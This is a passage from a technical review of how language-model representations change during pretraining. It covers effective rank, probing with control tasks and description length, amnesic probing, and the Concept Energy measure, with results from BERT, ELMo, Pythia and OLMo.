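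They associate this growing sensitivity with a rise in effective rank during pretraining. But in the SciQ results for the same model, better checkpoints, which are generally later ones, have a lower rank. Both could be true if the two analyses cover different parts of a run in which the rank rises and falls more than once. In that case, we couldn't tell from the rank alone how sensitive a checkpoint will be to fine-tuning.

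### Does effective rank explain performance?

Following one training run can't separate the effect of effective rank from everything else that changes during training. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 108 small models for *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*. The models came in six sizes, from 4 to 75 million parameters excluding embeddings, with 18 versions of each size. The versions differed in batch size (how much text goes into each update), weight decay (how strongly training shrinks the weights), learning rate, or the amount of training text (8 to 128 billion tokens).

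Kulkarni and colleagues mainly measure the readout matrix rather than hidden states. Each row of this matrix corresponds to a token in the vocabulary, whereas each of Li and colleagues' vectors corresponds to a text. Kulkarni and colleagues also use the matrix's singular values instead of the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix, which are squared singular values. For the earlier shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, this would raise the effective rank from 2.6 to 3.6. They then divide the effective rank by the largest possible rank to get a percentage.

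Models with a higher readout rank usually had a lower loss, but there were many exceptions. Among models with 28 million parameters and a loss near 5, the rank ranged from about 40% to 80%. Among the smallest models with a loss of around 6.5, it ranged from 10% to 80%. Many of the models with a high rank but poor performance had trained on relatively little text with large batches.

These exceptions make sense once we compare how each training choice affected rank and loss:

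| Change in training | Readout rank | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | rises | improves, then gets worse |
| Stronger weight decay | rises | worse in the smallest models, better in larger ones up to a point |
| Learning rate ends at 10% of its peak instead of near zero | rises | gets worse |
| More training text | rises | improves |

Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that with small batches, the most common tokens dominate each update and push many rows of the readout in similar directions. Large batches average this out, but they can blur finer distinctions, leaving a high-rank readout that predicts poorly. The last row of the table is harder to interpret than the others because the runs with more text also used larger batches to keep the number of steps manageable.

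They also tested the claim that a low readout rank makes small models deteriorate late in training. Pythia 14M does get worse near the end, as its readout rank drops sharply. But when they trained an OLMo-style model with the same configuration except for how it combines attention with the feed-forward network, neither its rank nor its loss deteriorated. Another version, trained on less text with smaller batches, had a much lower rank and still did not get worse, so a low rank isn't enough to cause the deterioration.

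A low rank mattered more when they quantised the weights, storing them with less precision to save memory. The smallest models with a very low readout rank lost much more accuracy than the others. Cheng and colleagues found something closer to the opposite for hidden states. Their model with the lowest effective rank late in training, which had first trained on formal logic, was the most robust when they set 40% of its weights to zero. The two studies measured different things and compressed the models differently, so they don't contradict each other, but neither supports a general rule that a high or low rank makes a model more robust.

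Kulkarni and colleagues did analyse hidden states as well, using the last token's vector at the last layer, as Li and colleagues did. The effective rank of these vectors varied much less between training setups than the readout rank. The table gives the rank correlations with loss on text like the training data:

| | Effective rank of readout | Effective rank of last-token vectors |
|---|---|---|
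| No controls | −0.70 | 0.77 |
| Controlling for all training settings | −0.13 | −0.12 |

The correlation for hidden states was positive before any controls, meaning that a higher rank went with a higher loss. Controlling for only model size and amount of training text reduced it to −0.01. With all the controls, neither correlation was significant. When the loss was already predicted from model size, computation and training text, adding either kind of rank raised the variance explained by less than 1 percentage point.

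These controls may be too strict. If larger batches lowered the loss by raising the rank, controlling for batch size would hide that effect. The exceptions are stronger evidence, because they show directly that a model can be bad with a high rank or good with a low one. The relationship may also depend on model size. Among the largest models, which had 75 million parameters, the correlation between readout rank and loss was still −0.48 after the controls. But there were only 18 of these models, and they are far smaller than OLMo 2 7B.

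Kulkarni and colleagues reverse Li and colleagues' result when describing it, associating low rank with n-gram matching and high rank with generalisation. The two sets of results are still compatible. Effective rank could follow the same sequence within each training run and yet be useless for choosing between two finished models, because batch size and weight decay also affect it. Neither study supports stopping a run because its rank has started to fall. Accuracy kept improving after that point in Li and colleagues' results, and some of Kulkarni and colleagues' best models had a fairly low rank.

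### Why rank can fall while complexity rises

Effective rank and information-plane estimates sometimes differ on when a model is compressing. Li and colleagues found that effective rank contracted late in training in Pythia models, including the 6.9-billion-parameter one, whereas Conklin and colleagues estimated that the same model's complexity was still expanding at the end of training. Similarly, OLMo 2 1B's effective rank went through the three phases, but its complexity never clearly settled into compression.

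This is possible because the two methods measure different things:

| | Li and colleagues' effective rank | Conklin and colleagues' complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | the last one in each text | all of them |
| Layers | the last one | the average over all layers |
| Mean vector | subtracted | kept |
| Vector length | affects the result | ignored |
| Input labels | not used | used |

Changing only the lengths of vectors can change their effective rank without changing the soft entropy behind the complexity estimate. Four vectors of length 1 pointing east, north, west and south vary equally in two directions, so their effective rank is 2. If the east and west vectors grow to length 3, 90% of the variance is horizontal, and the effective rank falls to 1.4. The soft entropy stays the same because the vectors still point in the same directions.

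A change in the mean can also make soft entropy and effective rank diverge, because a large component shared by all the vectors lowers soft entropy but does not affect effective rank.

Effective rank can fall while token complexity rises, even without changes in length or in the mean. Suppose the average vectors for two equally common tokens differ along one direction, which gives that direction a variance of 1. Context scatters each token's vectors along ten other directions, with a variance of 1 in each. The effective rank is 11. If the variance from context falls to 0.1 in each of the ten directions, the effective rank falls to 6.3. But each token's vectors are now closer together relative to the distance between the two tokens, so the token is easier to identify from its vector, and token complexity can rise.

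The difference in tokens could matter too. The last token of a 512-token text has hundreds of tokens before it, while an average over all positions includes many positions with little context. The difference in layers may matter less, because Li and colleagues found the same phases in intermediate layers.

Nobody appears to have tested which of these differences explains the disagreement. A good start would be to calculate both measures on the same Pythia 6.9B vectors, first for only the last token at the last layer and then for all tokens at every layer. If the disagreement remained in both cases, scaling every vector to length 1 before calculating the effective rank would show how much of it comes from vector length.

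## When do linguistic properties become readable by a probe?

Effective rank depends on how widely the vectors vary, but not on what the variation represents. A probe tests for one chosen property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. Researchers can train a new probe at each checkpoint to track how easy that property is to read from the vectors.

### From labelled words to a curve

The usual probe is linear. It multiplies a vector $z$ by a matrix $A$, adds a constant for each label (together written $b$), and turns the resulting scores into probabilities for the labels $y$:

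$$p(y \mid z) = \text{softmax}(Az + b)$$

To probe for parts of speech, we take sentences whose words are labelled, such as "boat" as a noun and "drifted" as a verb, run them through a checkpoint, and collect the vectors. Training the probe adjusts $A$ and $b$ to predict these labels but leaves the language model's weights unchanged. We then test the probe on new sentences and repeat the process at the next checkpoint.

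Each checkpoint needs its own probe because the directions that separate nouns from verbs can change between checkpoints. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) also trains a separate probe for every layer. Other studies use one probe that combines all the layers with learned weights. This gives a single score per checkpoint, but a property can move between layers without changing the score.

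### Why accuracy misleads

"Boat" is almost always a noun. A probe that can identify the word from its vector can learn from its own training data that "boat" is a noun, even if the language model doesn't group nouns together. This also works when the model's weights are random, because every token has its own random embedding.

In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) probed BERT models before any training and found F1 scores above 60% for parts of speech and for coreference (whether two expressions refer to the same thing). F1 combines the share of a probe's predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds. They think the probes had probably memorised the random embeddings.

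In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) put an untrained network on top of ELMo's trained word embeddings. A linear probe on this network identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.6% on the second layer of the fully trained ELMo, so training that layer barely improved the probe's accuracy.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang's remedy is to train the same kind of probe on a control task with random labels. Each word in the vocabulary gets one random tag and keeps it in every sentence, so "boat" might always be a preposition. To do well, the probe has to recognise the word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

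$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}$$

Suppose a model has two-dimensional vectors, and four words always have the same vector:

| Word | Vector | Real label | Control label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "boat" | (1, 1) | noun | A |
| "river" | (1, −1) | noun | B |
| "arrive" | (−1, 1) | verb | B |
| "sing" | (−1, −1) | verb | A |

A linear probe can get every real label right by checking whether the first number is positive. No straight line separates A from B, so its best score on the control task is three out of four. Its selectivity is 100 − 75 = 25 points. A probe with a hidden layer can learn both sets of labels perfectly, so its selectivity is 0. Its perfect score on nouns and verbs therefore isn't evidence that the model groups them. (A random draw could also happen to match the real labels, which is one reason to use thousands of words.)

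Hewitt and Liang found a similar contrast for parts of speech in ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Selectivity can also rank layers differently than accuracy does. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but its selectivity was higher there, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps the probe with both part-of-speech tagging and the control task. The same could happen between checkpoints. If word identity becomes harder to read during training, part-of-speech accuracy can fall even as nouns and verbs become better separated.

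A linear probe isn't automatically selective. If each word has a single $d$-dimensional vector, the probe can usually fit any two-way labelling of $d+1$ words, which is 4,097 words for a model as wide as OLMo 2 7B. Selectivity therefore depends on the width of the model and the size of the vocabulary as well as on how the model arranges its vectors.

The method also assumes that success on the control task is due to the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which replaces the classifier with a learned prompt, questions this. The prompt scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, although other tests suggested that it relied less on its own learning than ordinary probes do. The control task requires only word identity, which the vectors contain. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that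 a representation genuinely encodes the property, which goes a little too far because selectivity can rise just because the control score falls.

### Counting bits instead of errors

A probe might reach 97% accuracy after ten examples or only after a million. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, include the effort needed to reach that accuracy in their score. They imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the vectors, but only the sender has the labels. The description length is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels, including the bits that account for the probe used to compress them.

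In the online version, the sender transmits a few labels without any compression. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels and use its predictions to compress the next block, before training again on everything sent so far. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. With $K$ possible labels and blocks that end at positions $t_1, \dots, t_S$, the total is

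$$L = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_j \mid z_j)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels.

Suppose a probe learns to label eight words as nouns or verbs. The first two labels take 1 bit each to encode. If two examples are enough for the probe to give the next two correct labels a probability of 0.8 each, those take 0.64 bits together. If it then gives the last four a probability of 0.9 each, they take 0.61 bits together, for a total of 3.25. Now suppose the probe still gives each correct label a probability of 0.5 after two examples but does equally well after four. The total rises to 4.61 bits, even though the final probe is just as accurate.

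The other version, variational coding, transmits the probe's weights as well as the labels. Its length is

$$L = \text{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\sum_{i}\log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid z_i)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a distribution over weights that both sides agree on in advance, $\beta$ is the distribution after training, and the KL divergence is the number of bits needed to describe the change. Weights that don't need to be precise take few bits to describe, so a simple rule gets a short code.

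Voita and Titov applied both versions to the real and random part-of-speech tags for ELMo. These are the variational results, in thousands of bits. A code that treated all 45 tags as equally likely would need about 5,100.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
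| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

For the word embeddings, accuracy was higher on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took 64% more bits to encode. When Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on these embeddings, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Description length also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, ELMo's first layer reached 97.8% accuracy and a version with random weights above the embeddings reached 95.7%, but the random version needed 31% more bits.

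### The information was there all along

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as an estimate of the mutual information between a property $Y$ and the vectors $Z$. If $H_q(Y\mid Z)$ is the probe's average loss in bits, then

$$I(Y;Z) \geq H(Y) - H_q(Y\mid Z)$$

Pimentel and colleagues argue that we should use the most accurate probe available, however complex, because a probe with a lower loss gives an estimate closer to the true value. They also object to choosing probes by selectivity, which penalises memorisation, because memorising words is part of knowing a language.

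By the data processing inequality, however, the vectors can't contain more information about the property than the sentence $S$ does:

$$I(Y;Z) \leq I(Y;S)$$

If every sentence produces different vectors, the vectors contain all the sentence's information about parts of speech. The exact mutual information between vectors and input was useless for tracking training for the same reason. An untrained network already gives different sentences different vectors, so training can only make the information easier to extract. "Readable" therefore always means readable by a particular kind of probe with a particular amount of data. Description length makes part of this explicit because it increases when the probe has to be more complex or needs more data.

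For some properties, the highest possible probe score is also lower for causal models such as Pythia than for BERT, because a causal model's vector for a word can't reflect the words after it. In "Love is blind", only the later words show that "love" is a noun.

Pimentel and colleagues measured how much context contributes by comparing a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. Parts of speech in English had an entropy of 3.61 bits. The fastText vectors left 0.39 bits of uncertainty and BERT's left 0.23, so context reduced the uncertainty by only 0.16 bits. For dependency labels, such as subject or object, it reduced the uncertainty by 0.55 bits, out of an entropy of 4.48. In Basque, BERT did worse than fastText on parts of speech. BERT's vectors can't actually contain less information about parts of speech than fastText's, so this result must reflect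 the limits of the probes and data.

### Four studies of BERT-like models

Early checkpoint studies of transformers used BERT and related models. In *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020) trained ALBERT, a variant of BERT that uses the same weights in every layer. They used linear probes for parts of speech, constituents (types of phrase), coreference and semantic roles (who did what to whom). They found that all four scores followed similar curves in layer 8 and concluded that syntax and semantics develop at the same time.

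Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Across Time*, retrained RoBERTa, another relative of BERT. Linguistic scores improved quickly, factual and commonsense scores improved more slowly, and scores on most reasoning tests improved little. However, they measured facts through the model's own predictions and many linguistic properties through probes, so part of the difference in speed could come from the method. Scores on tests of whether the model preferred grammatical sentences also improved quickly, which makes this less of a worry. Probe scores and behaviour can still diverge, and *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) compares them for subject–verb agreement in Pythia 410M.

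In *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa on WikiText-103, a much smaller collection of Wikipedia text. They argue that flaws in the probe matter less when comparing checkpoints, because the probe and the size of the vectors stay the same. Keeping these fixed controls for the probe's capacity, but not for changes in how easily the probe can recognise individual words.

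Müller-Eberstein and colleagues used five training runs of BERT and nine tasks. The first official checkpoint after initialisation was at step 20,000, when many scores were already close to their final values. They therefore retrained the early part of each run and saved 29 more checkpoints.

| Model | Length of training | Finished early | Finished later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 1 million steps | parts of speech and constituents, by step 100,000 | semantic roles peaked near step 150,000, then fell slightly |
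| RoBERTa | 1 million steps | linguistic probes reached 97% of their best average score by step 200,000 | most factual and commonsense tests needed over 500,000 steps |
| RoBERTa on WikiText-103 | best checkpoint near epoch 450 | syntax, by epochs 30–60 | names and semantic roles |
| BERT | 2 million steps | parts of speech and topic, by about step 10,000 | dependencies and coreference, around step 100,000; names later still |

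BERT's scores rose most steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000. Step 10,000 is 0.5% of the full run, which is why Müller-Eberstein and colleagues conclude that models acquire syntax rapidly after 0.5% of training.

### How far do the probes move?

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also compared the probes themselves. If a linear probe separates two labels with the weights (1, 0) at one checkpoint and (1, 1) at the next, the angle between its directions is 45°. A probe with more labels spans several directions, known as its subspace. To compare two probes, they construct perpendicular unit vectors that span each subspace, put them in the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_B$, and calculate

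$$\theta_i = \arccos \sigma_i(Q_A^\top Q_B)$$

where $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the product. An angle of 0° means a shared direction, and 90° means a direction in one subspace is perpendicular to the other.

Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, the subspaces moved by about 45° from one checkpoint to the next. At the end of training they still moved by 5–20°, although most scores had almost stopped changing. Description length continued to fall after part-of-speech F1 levelled off. Training a second probe on a fresh sample from the same checkpoint would show how much of the 5–20° is due to the probe rather than the model.

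Probes from runs with different starting weights were always more than 80° apart. Two random directions in BERT's 768 dimensions are typically about 88° apart, so the probes were nearly unrelated. The runs could still have learned the same things, because two models can have the same arrangement of vectors in different rotations.

The subspaces for parts of speech and dependencies overlapped more than those for less related tasks. The overlap between related tasks peaked between steps 10,000 and 100,000, then weakened. But related tasks already overlapped more at step 0, so some of this pattern must come from the datasets, perhaps because the labels depend on the same words.

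### Does syntax really come first?

The ALBERT curves and those from the other studies differ less than the conclusions drawn from them. In ALBERT, probe scores for semantic roles peaked about 50,000 steps after those for parts of speech levelled off. In BERT, most scores began to climb at about the same time but levelled off at different times. It is fair to say that the properties develop together if we judge by when scores start to climb, and that syntax develops first if we judge by when they level off.

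The choice of layer is a more likely explanation for the difference than the labels or ALBERT's shared weights. Chiang and colleagues' main result comes from layer 8, while Müller-Eberstein and colleagues combined all layers and found that tasks moved between layers until about step 500,000. The fall in ALBERT's semantic-role score could mean that this information had become easier to read elsewhere in the model. The labels are unlikely to be the main reason, because Chiang and colleagues and Nikoulina and colleagues both used parts of speech, constituents and semantic roles from OntoNotes, a collection of labelled text. Shared weights are less likely because Chiang and colleagues report similar results for BERT and ELECTRA.

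Widely spaced checkpoints can also hide the order in which properties become readable. Without the extra BERT checkpoints, probe performance on parts of speech and several slower tasks would all have seemed to improve in one jump before step 20,000.

The reported timing also depends on how a study defines "finished". Liu and colleagues used 97% of the best score, while Müller-Eberstein and colleagues used 90% of the final score. If a probe's score climbs steadily from 60% to 95%, it reaches 90% of its final value after 73% of the improvement, but 97% only after 92% of the improvement. Two studies with quite similar curves can therefore report that learning finished at 0.5% of training in one and 20% in the other.

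The BERT results don't fit a simple split between syntax and semantics. Topic, which is about meaning, became readable as quickly as parts of speech, while dependencies took as long as coreference. Individual words often reveal both topic and part of speech.

### Word-level clues and newer models

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, provides the best evidence for this explanation. The study used 37 checkpoints from the early rerun of OLMo 2 1B and pairs of sentences that differ in one property. It averaged each sentence's vectors and recorded when the accuracy of a linear probe, averaged over layers, first reached 70%. The table compares this with a classifier that uses only which words a sentence contains:

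| Property | Example of the difference | Word-only accuracy | Probe reaches 70% | Probe at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral words | "betrayed" or "greeted" | 86% | step 1,000 | 96% |
| Sentiment | "excellent" or "terrible" | 80% | step 2,000 | 98% |
| Moral meaning in context | lying to "protect" or to "humiliate" | 63% | step 5,000 | 77% |
| Grammaticality | "the finished report" or "finished the report" | 59% | step 6,000 | 77% |

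Here syntax is the last property to become readable. The better the words alone separate the sentences, the earlier the probe succeeds. With only four properties, this exact order would occur by chance one time in 24, and the training step at which moral meaning in context became readable varied from 4,000 to 7,000 between data splits.

The fixed 70% threshold also exaggerates the delays, because it is less than halfway from chance to the final score for moral words but almost three-quarters of the way for grammaticality. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (2026) instead fits a curve to each property's scores, which would let researchers compare, say, the halfway points.

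Reblitz-Richardson checked whether the probe for moral meaning had just memorised words by training it on three types of sentence and testing it on a fourth, whose key words were almost entirely different. On the final OLMo 2 1B model, the probe was right 85% of the time, compared with 60% for the word-only classifier. In the early checkpoints, this ability to generalise to the fourth type developed between steps 2,000 and 9,000. This is a stronger test than accuracy on similar sentences, and the older studies would benefit from something like it.

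Word categories appear even earlier in Pythia. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tested 35 of them in the 160-million-parameter model, counting a category as decodable only if its score stayed above a threshold for three checkpoints in a row. All 35 became decodable between steps 128 and 1,000 (0.3 to 2.1 billion tokens), 19 at step 256. The median score began near the level for random baselines, so an untrained network can't explain the result. Pythia 1B's readout matrix followed the same timetable, although the study didn't repeat the random baselines there. Rivière and Trott found that Pythia's vectors came to reflect word meaning in context at around steps 1,000 and 2,000, so information about single words again developed before information about context.

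Many checkpoint series start too late to show when linguistic properties become readable by a probe. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* uses 12 Pythia checkpoints up to step 1,000, but its first OLMo 2 7B checkpoint is at step 1,000, after 4.2 billion tokens.

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed Pythia 6.9B and OLMo 2 7B for inflection (such as past tense or plural) and for the lexeme, which is "walk" for "walked". Inflection accuracy was already high at the earliest checkpoints, and inflection selectivity soon settled. Lexeme accuracy was highest early on and tended to fall, while lexeme selectivity slowly rose, so the control score must have fallen even faster than accuracy. This fits Conklin's finding that vectors become organised by token first and by context later.

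However, selectivity is less useful for lexemes than for inflection. A lexeme is nearly an arbitrary label for each word form, like the labels in the control task. A probe can learn either kind of label by recognising the word. In finished models, selectivity was near zero for lexemes and between 0.4 and 0.6 for inflection. The low value for lexemes may reflect the design of the test more than any lack of structure in the vectors.

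In OLMo 2 1B, probe accuracy on moral words reached about 95% by step 4,000 and then barely changed. Reblitz-Richardson therefore added random noise to the vectors and measured how much it took to bring accuracy below 60%, where a smaller amount would suggest a more fragile representation. Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, this amount fell from 18.3 to 4.7, but it rose slightly, from 13.8 to 15.0, when the noise was scaled to the size of the vectors. Reblitz-Richardson recommends the unscaled version for comparisons within a layer, but these results suggest it is unreliable for comparing checkpoints, because the size of the vectors also changes during training.

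## Does a readable concept mean that the model is learning or using it?

A probe can find a concept in a model's vectors even if the model doesn't use it. For example, "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are", not "is". Suppose the final vector is (1, 0) after a plural subject and (−1, 0) after a singular one, so a probe can read the subject's number from the first entry. The model scores each verb using that verb's row in the readout matrix. If the row for "are" minus the row for "is" equals (0, 1), both verbs always get the same score. If training changes this difference to (1, 0), "are" will score higher after plural subjects and "is" after singular ones. Setting the vector's first entry to zero would then return the model to chance.

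So there are four things to test for, and they needn't happen at the same point in training:

| Event | Test |
|---|---|
| The concept is decodable | A probe predicts it from new vectors |
| The loss is sensitive to it | Small changes along the probe's directions have an unusually large effect on the loss |
| The model's outputs express it | The model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" |
| The model uses it | Removing the concept from the vectors changes the predictions |

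### Removing a property from the vectors

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test for use by removing a property and checking whether the model's predictions get worse. To remove a single direction $w$ from a vector $z$, we subtract the part of $z$ that lies along it:

$$z' = z - \frac{w\cdot z}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

Removing one probe's directions is rarely enough, because a new probe can often find the property in other directions. Elazar and colleagues therefore repeatedly train a probe and remove its directions, until a probe trained on what remains does barely better than always guessing the most common label.

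Removing hundreds of directions damages the vectors regardless of what those directions contain, so one control removes the same number of random directions for comparison. A second control gives the model the correct labels for the removed property and retrains the part that makes the prediction. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the damage.

They applied this to the last layer of BERT, which predicted words correctly 94% of the time before any removal:

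| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Parts of speech, 45 tags | 90% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Parts of speech, 12 tags | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Named entities | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 22 | 94% | 94% |

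A probe identified phrase boundaries with accuracy well above the guessing rate of about 59%, yet removing them did not harm the model's predictions. Across the six properties, the correlation between probe accuracy and a property's importance was only 0.09. Six properties are too few to rule out a real correlation, so the phrase boundaries are better evidence that a model's predictions may not depend on something a probe can easily detect.

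The result for dependency labels is much weaker, because removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions destroys nearly everything. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the tests and compared the original method with more precise ones. One of these, mean projection, removes just one direction per label, from the average of all the other vectors to the average for that label.

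| Word accuracy after removing | Original method | Equal number of random directions | Mean projection | Equal number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 9% | 5% | 79% | 94% |
| Parts of speech, 45 tags | 15% | 5% | 65% | 94% |
| Parts of speech, 12 tags | 73% | 90% | 87% | 94% |

With the original method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal in two of the three cases. With mean projection, targeted removal always did more damage, and the accuracy of probes for the removed property fell to near or below the guessing rate. LEACE, a method that provably removes everything a linear probe could use, gave similar results. So BERT seems to use parts of speech and dependencies, but the effect is far smaller than in the original results.

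In these tests, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, BERT's accuracy was 57%. Removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags from its representations reduced this to 33%, while removing random directions instead left it at 55%. Accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". Removing the tag information did the most damage around layers 3 and 12, but probes could read the tags accurately only towards the last layers, so the layer where a property is easiest to read isn't necessarily the one where it matters most.

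If removing a property doesn't harm the model's performance, that doesn't prove the model never uses the property. The method removes only what a linear probe can find, and the model may have finished using the property in an earlier layer. Later layers can also recover what was removed earlier. When BERT could see the word, removing the 12 tags from any of its first seven layers reduced probe accuracy in later layers by only 6 to 13 percentage points.

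### Interventions during training

These experiments used a fully trained BERT. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) intervened on a 160-million-parameter model at a training checkpoint where it did worse than chance in a forced choice between names. A linear direction in the model's vectors distinguished repeated names from new ones. Removing that direction should have raised accuracy if it was causing the errors, but accuracy fell from 31.7% to 29.0%, and subtracting four times as much lowered it to 23.0%. The first drop is about eight of the 300 answers, so the experiment is better evidence that the direction wasn't causing the errors than that the model needed it.

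Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, added probe directions to the vectors of six Pythia models at eight checkpoints. Probes could read the target almost perfectly from step 1,000, but in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, adding the probe's direction affected the answer no more than adding a random vector of the same size. The models may still have used the information, because the direction that lets a probe tell labels apart may only be correlated with the one the model responds to. Xun's two preregistered tests of when the effects begin were also inconclusive.

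### Measuring the sensitivity of the loss

Even if a model doesn't use a concept yet, training may already be acting on the directions that encode it. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) introduce a measure of this called Concept Energy. It is calculated separately for each layer and checkpoint:

1. Train a linear probe for the concept. A probe with $C$ labels has $C-1$ directions, and one that predicts a quantity has a single direction. Write them as perpendicular unit vectors in the columns of a matrix $U$.
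2. Run ordinary text through the model and compute the gradient $g$ of the next-token loss with respect to the layer's vector. The gradient points in the direction in which a small change would raise the loss fastest.
3. Calculate the share of the squared gradient that lies within the probe's directions:

$$\pi = \frac{\sum \lVert U^\top g\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert g\rVert^2}$$

4. Compare this with a random set of $k$ directions in a $d$-dimensional space, whose average share is $k/d$. The result is the optimisation engagement:

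$$\text{OE} = \log_2\frac{\pi}{k/d}$$

5. Do the same for a control task with random labels, and subtract:

$$\text{Concept Energy} = \text{OE}_{\text{real}} - \text{OE}_{\text{control}}$$

Pythia 410M has vectors of 1,024 numbers, and its part-of-speech probe has 15 directions, so the random share is 1.5%. If the probe's directions hold 2.9% of the squared gradient, their engagement is 1. If the control's directions hold 2.1%, their engagement is about 0.5. The Concept Energy is the difference, about 0.5.

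Both probes have the same number of directions, so the random baseline cancels out and Concept Energy is $\log_2(\pi_{\text{real}}/\pi_{\text{control}})$. The median for parts of speech in Pythia 410M from step 64 onwards was 0.38, which means the real probe's directions held about 1.3 times as much of the squared gradient as the control's.

A high value doesn't tell us which way the loss is pushing, since squaring removes the sign. A falling value is also ambiguous. If "are" and "is" were the only two tokens and "are" were correct, the gradient at the final vector would be

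$$g = -(1-p)\,(w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}})$$

where $p$ is the probability of "are" and each $w$ is a readout row. As the model gets better at agreement, $p$ approaches 1 and this gradient disappears. Concept Energy can therefore fall because the model has mastered a concept and most of the remaining loss comes from elsewhere. Wang and colleagues themselves caution that the measure isn't evidence that the model relies on the concept.

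### Does the sensitivity come first?

Wang and colleagues applied this to Pythia 410M and 1B at 19 checkpoints, from step 1 to step 143,000. They used 12 concepts, five of which were statistics such as how common a token is or how strongly it is associated with the preceding one. The other seven were parts of speech, three properties of dependencies, named entities, and broad categories of noun and verb meaning. They took the gradients from up to eight positions in each of 1,000 Wikipedia texts.

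In the 1-billion-parameter model, Concept Energy was positive in 59% of the measurements from the first 32 steps and in 90% of those from step 64 on. For most of the seven linguistic concepts, it peaked between steps 64 and 1,000.

They then compared the first clear peak in Concept Energy with the steepest rise in decodability, which they measured as selectivity. Events less than half a checkpoint interval apart counted as simultaneous. In Pythia 410M, the peak came first for 11 of the 12 concepts, and in Pythia 1B for nine. But the first peak is only one way to date a curve that may have several peaks, and the other two definitions they tried gave weaker results:

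| Event in Concept Energy | Pythia 410M: earlier / same / later | Pythia 1B: earlier / same / later |
|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11 / 1 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 1 |
| Highest value | 8 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
| Half of the total positive area | 4 / 5 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 3 |

About 45% of the layer curves in each model had more than one peak, and taking the earliest favours an early date. Some of these peaks may be noise. The five statistical concepts have only one probe direction each, and Wang and colleagues calculate that this makes their random fluctuations nearly four times as large as those for parts of speech. The part-of-speech curves were the cleanest, with exactly one peak in every layer of both models. That peak coincided with the rise in decodability in the smaller model and came slightly after it in the larger one.

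The half-area definition has the opposite bias, because Concept Energy often stays positive long after its first peak, and each later checkpoint adds to the total. A fairer comparison would use the steepest rise for both curves. This might well put Concept Energy first again, since a curve rises before it peaks. The evidence so far suggests that the loss often becomes sensitive to a concept's directions early in training, but not that this reliably happens before the concept becomes easier to read.

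For subject–verb agreement in Pythia 410M, Wang and colleagues could also compare both events with behaviour:

| Event | Training step |
|---|---|
| Steepest rise in decodability | 297 |
| First peak in Concept Energy | 357 |
| Steepest rise in the model's accuracy on agreement | 1,414 |

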